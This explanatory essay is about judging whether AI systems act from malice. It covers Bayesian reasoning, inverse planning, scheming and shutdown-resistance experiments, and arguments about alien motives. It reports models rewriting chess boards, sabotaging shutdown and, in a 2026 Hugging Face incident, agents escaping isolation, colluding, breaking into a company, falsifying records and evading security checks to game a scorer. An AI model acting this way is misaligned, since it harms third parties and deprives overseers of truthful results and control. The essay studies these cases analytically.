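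Suppose 30% of an honest system's plans look strange, compared with 10% of a malicious system's. Seeing a strange plan then lowers the probability of malice from 1% to about 0.3%, while seeing an ordinary one raises it to about 1.3%. These changes are small, but if the firm checked only strange plans, it would miss 90% of the malicious system's plans.

The same applies to concealment, because a system that hides something well leaves nothing for the firm to find. With the earlier figures, finding no sign of concealment lowers the probability of malice only from 1% to about 0.8%.

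If malicious systems are instead clumsy or have unusual aims, their plans may look strange more often than those of honest systems. Without a reason to favour either assumption, a forecaster should treat strangeness as weak evidence that could point either way, and look at what the plan would do.

### Inferring goals from actions

*Inverse planning* is a systematic way to infer an agent's goal from its actions. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable the actions make each possible goal, as in the example of the robot arm and the two cups. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether this describes how people judge goals. People watched animated figures move around obstacles and judged where the figures were heading. Their judgements closely matched those of an inverse planning model.

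Models of this kind usually assume that an agent is more likely to choose an action the better it serves the goal, without always choosing the best. A common formula for the probability of action *a* given goal *g* is

P(*a* | *g*) = e^(β × U_g(*a*)) / Σ e^(β × U_g(*b*)),

where U_g(*a*) is the value of *a* for goal *g*, the sum covers every available action *b*, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. With β at 0 it chooses at random, and with a very high β it nearly always chooses the best action.

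Suppose the delivery system has three options, and its goal is either to speed up deliveries or to harm the firm. The probabilities in the table assume that β is 1.

| Action | Value for speed | Chance if the goal is speed | Value for harm | Chance if the goal is harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease in Leeds | 3 | 71% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Lease in York | 2 | 26% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Cancel the vans' insurance | 0 | 3.5% | 3 | 91% |

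If the system cancels the insurance, the likelihood ratio is about 26, and the probability that it wants to harm the firm rises from 1% to about 21%. If the system is much less reliable, with β at 0.2, it would cancel the insurance 23% of the time when it wanted speed and 48% of the time when it wanted to do harm. The same act would then raise the probability of a harmful goal only to about 2%. How strongly the act indicates a harmful goal therefore depends on how competent we think the system is.

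Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how serious this problem is in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat an agent's behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner that turns goals into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. If the delivery system always chooses the fastest plan, at least three explanations fit equally well.

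| Supposed goal | Supposed planner | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deliveries | Always chooses the best plan for its goal | Chooses the fastest plan |
| Slow deliveries | Always chooses the worst plan for its goal | Chooses the fastest plan |
| None | Follows a fixed rule to choose the fastest plan | Chooses the fastest plan |

Under the second explanation, the system is as malicious as possible about deliveries but so incompetent that it always picks the action that worst serves its aim. Observing more of its choices wouldn't rule this out, because both explanations imply the same choice every time.

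Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program, isn't enough to reject the second explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner turns the first explanation into the second and adds only a few characters to the program. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to its goals, for example that it usually acts competently.

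This limits what we can learn about motives more than what we can forecast. Someone who knew exactly what the system would do in every situation could ignore the table. But the explanations would matter if the firm improved the planner, because a system with the first goal would keep choosing fast plans, while one with the second goal would start choosing slow ones. The proof applies to an observer who has only the behaviour and a preference for simplicity. In practice, observers also know something about how developers built and trained the system, which makes some combinations much more plausible than others.

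### Mistaking stories for intentions

People are quick to see intentions in things that behave a little like them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers admired such cases without working out how often a suitable pair of signs would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

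The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found similar weaknesses in studies of AI. In one, models played chess against Stockfish, and OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included moves that were only unexpected, because the model might be trying to confuse the engine. A model that plays badly will also make unexpected moves, so counting them as hacks is the mistake described in the equal-improbability argument.

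They also criticise tests whose conclusions depend on a sinister story. If a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, it may sometimes do one and sometimes the other, and researchers may then report that it resists shutdown. But a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat. The comparison helps separate confusion from intention, but wavering about shutdown is still more dangerous, because the system may fail to stop when someone needs it to.

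Another problem is that testers deliberately search for bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes the criticism that such searches don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, and that the findings often have benign explanations. Suppose a harmless model has a 1% chance of doing something that looks malicious in any one scenario. Testers who try 300 scenarios have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To judge the evidence, a reader needs to know how many scenarios the testers tried.

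Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, so they want better experiments. One way to improve the experiments is to find situations in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. *Model Incrimination* describes a method for doing this in six test environments. The investigators first list possible causes of a worrying action, including ordinary confusion, and then test them. According to a related post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the most effective test is to change the prompt or the environment and see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, the investigators found that DeepSeek R1's deception came from staying consistent with a record of its earlier actions that they had made up.

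These tests can go wrong if a change affects more than the investigator intended. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that if a scenario contains conflicting instructions or hints, investigators will often find these and learn little about the model's actual motives.

### Did models resist shutdown to survive?

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It reported that o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that models want to survive, but others disputed that interpretation.

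Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests a different explanation, that the model had also been instructed to solve the problems and couldn't do so if it shut down. The team ran several versions of a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so looking around or trying to save its answers first counted as not complying.

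| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown message may arrive, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The fourth row is the most informative about survival. If the model had a strong desire to survive, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more, but it never resisted. If a survival drive caused resistance in at least 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent runs would be at most about 0.004%. If the rate were only 0.1%, that chance would be about 37%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a strong survival drive, but little evidence against a weak one. The model may also have realised that the threat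 wasn't real, since its reasoning often described the situation as a possible trick or puzzle.

Google DeepMind found that the same instructions stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions had worked less well, which the DeepMind team confirmed by testing Palisade's wording. They took this as further evidence that small changes in wording matter a great deal. They think the experiment is better evidence of *accident risk*, in which unclear instructions lead to harm nobody intended, than of a model pursuing its own agenda, though they don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation.

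A reader objected in the comments that this misses why the behaviour is interesting. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, because shutdown would interfere with almost any task. A clear instruction can outweigh the reason to avoid shutdown without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction in advance against every harmful step that might help with a task. Someone defending the experiment's conclusion replied that avoiding shutdown because it would stop one particular task differs from having a general tendency, produced by training, to preserve oneself. The reader saw no important difference, because the same reasoning would apply to one task after another.

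Both sides accept that the model may have resisted because it wanted to finish the task. If so, survival was a means to that end, not a final goal, and the model was not acting out of malice, because it was trying to do something its user had asked for. The two sides still disagree about how models will behave when a harmful step would help and no instruction mentions it. The first row is closest to such a case, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the strict definition counts harmless delays together with sabotage.

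### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on security problems. An agent had to solve each problem by using one particular flaw in a program, but many of the problems could not be solved that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

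The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Breaking into a company unrelated to their task is a very strange way to pass a test, and someone who knew only that much might well suspect that the agents wanted to do damage.

Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive. They classed 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their answers, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Many agents already believed their own problem was impossible and hoped to learn how to make a false solution look genuine.

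The agents also worked hard to conceal their actions. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they did, and about 7% of the records contained some false entries, all of them apparently small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read these records. They also often tried to get past automated security checks. They rarely mentioned hiding anything from people, though some described harmful material misleadingly when they uploaded it to Hugging Face.

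The earlier table can show why the target of the concealment matters. Suppose a system that conceals something is trying to fool only a scorer in 90% of cases if it is gaming its objective, 20% if it is malicious, and 50% otherwise. Learning that the scorer was the only target then lowers the probability of malice from 29% to about 9%. These figures are invented, and some of the real agents tried to fool more than the scorer, so the example illustrates the direction of the change, not its size.

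This evidence about motives is weakened by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used because they had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words long. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted an agent's own view of events uncritically, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. They didn't notice it lying, but aren't confident they would have. If it would have described the agents' motives the same way whether or not the agents were malicious, the figure of 97 in 100 would not be evidence for or against malice.

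The agents' actions are a useful check on what they wrote. One agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier effort to fool the scorer, sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when they found none. An agent that wanted to damage the company would still have had reason to continue. Many agents also risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own high score. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to cooperate in some situations. Because the agents read one another's messages and followed one another's lead, their behavior doesn't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about motive.

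Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the task, so they hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions. Some also asked whether it was ethical. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher as manipulative. The investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a human, and only three to six in which an agent considered it.

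Whether this counts as malice depends on how strictly one reads the definition. A burglar may have nothing against the person he steals from. In that sense, the agents weren't hostile to OpenAI or Hugging Face, and they are better described as gaming a test with little regard for anyone else. But OpenAI ran the tests to find out what its agents could do, and the agents knowingly tried to give it false results, so they were working against its purposes even if they didn't aim to harm it. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes applies less here because the investigators had records of most of the agents' activity, but their warning about reading motives into a model's written reasoning still applies.

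### Caution without an accusation

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the incident as one of several in which well-trained models given innocuous instructions did things nobody intended. An attack does the same damage whatever the attacker's motive. The article also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Her figure is a judgement, not a measurement, but one can share it without believing that the agents were hostile.

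Weak evidence can also justify caution if a mistake would be very costly. Suppose the florist plan would cost the firm £5 million if the system were malicious, and an outside expert could reliably prevent that loss by examining the plan for £2,000. At a 1% probability of malice, the examination saves an expected £50,000, and it's worth paying for at any probability above 0.04%. Scrapping a system worth £10 million on the same evidence would make no sense, because the expected loss it prevents is only £50,000.

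But if strangeness doesn't change the probability of malice, this reasoning applies equally to ordinary plans that could do as much damage. The reason to single out the strange plan is the risk of error. The firm has sent many parcels through Leeds and knows what usually goes wrong there, but it has never worked with florists in Cardiff. It can investigate the plan on those grounds without accusing the system of malice.

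### Are alien motives dangerous?

A strange plan might also worry people because it suggests the system's motives are unlike ours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems a messy set of alien drives. They also argue that what such systems most want would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system would take over the world to get it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the motives may well be alien but doubts that this would lead to disaster.

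He thinks the argument works best for an AI that is free to shape the whole future according to its own long-term goals, where even slightly wrong goals could be disastrous. But developers can try to build systems that follow instructions safely, and the motives that matter most for this are those that make a system reject certain *actions*, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Suppose the delivery system has an odd fondness for order numbers that read the same backwards, but also firmly refuses to lie or break the law. It may be safer to employ than a greedy manager, even though its motives are stranger.

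Carlsmith compares a system with alien motives to a program that classifies images. Tiny changes to a picture can make such a program give an absurd answer that no person would give, so it evidently doesn't see as people do. It can still be reliable enough for everyday use. Similarly, the system with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations, but this could cause a catastrophe only if it happened when the system could gain power and led the system to take it. Like Thorstad, Carlsmith adds that a system's other motives can outweigh its reasons to seek power.

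He also complains that some people count every instance of bad AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This breaks the rules of probability, because if seeing bad behaviour is evidence for a claim, not seeing it must be evidence against that claim. Suppose the manager expects 30% of the system's plans to look strange, and intends to raise her probability of malice from 1% to 2% whenever one does. The average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, has to equal her present one, so she must lower it to about 0.6% whenever a plan looks ordinary.

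Carlsmith writes that most of the troubling incidents he had seen involved goals people can readily understand, such as being helpful or finishing a task. Agents at Hugging Face used an extraordinary method, but their main aim, passing a test, was also easy to understand. Carlsmith accepts, however, that the less human a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how it will apply them in a new situation. For instance, a system's refusal to deceive might cover false statements but not false records, and its developers might not find out until the difference mattered. He therefore considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.
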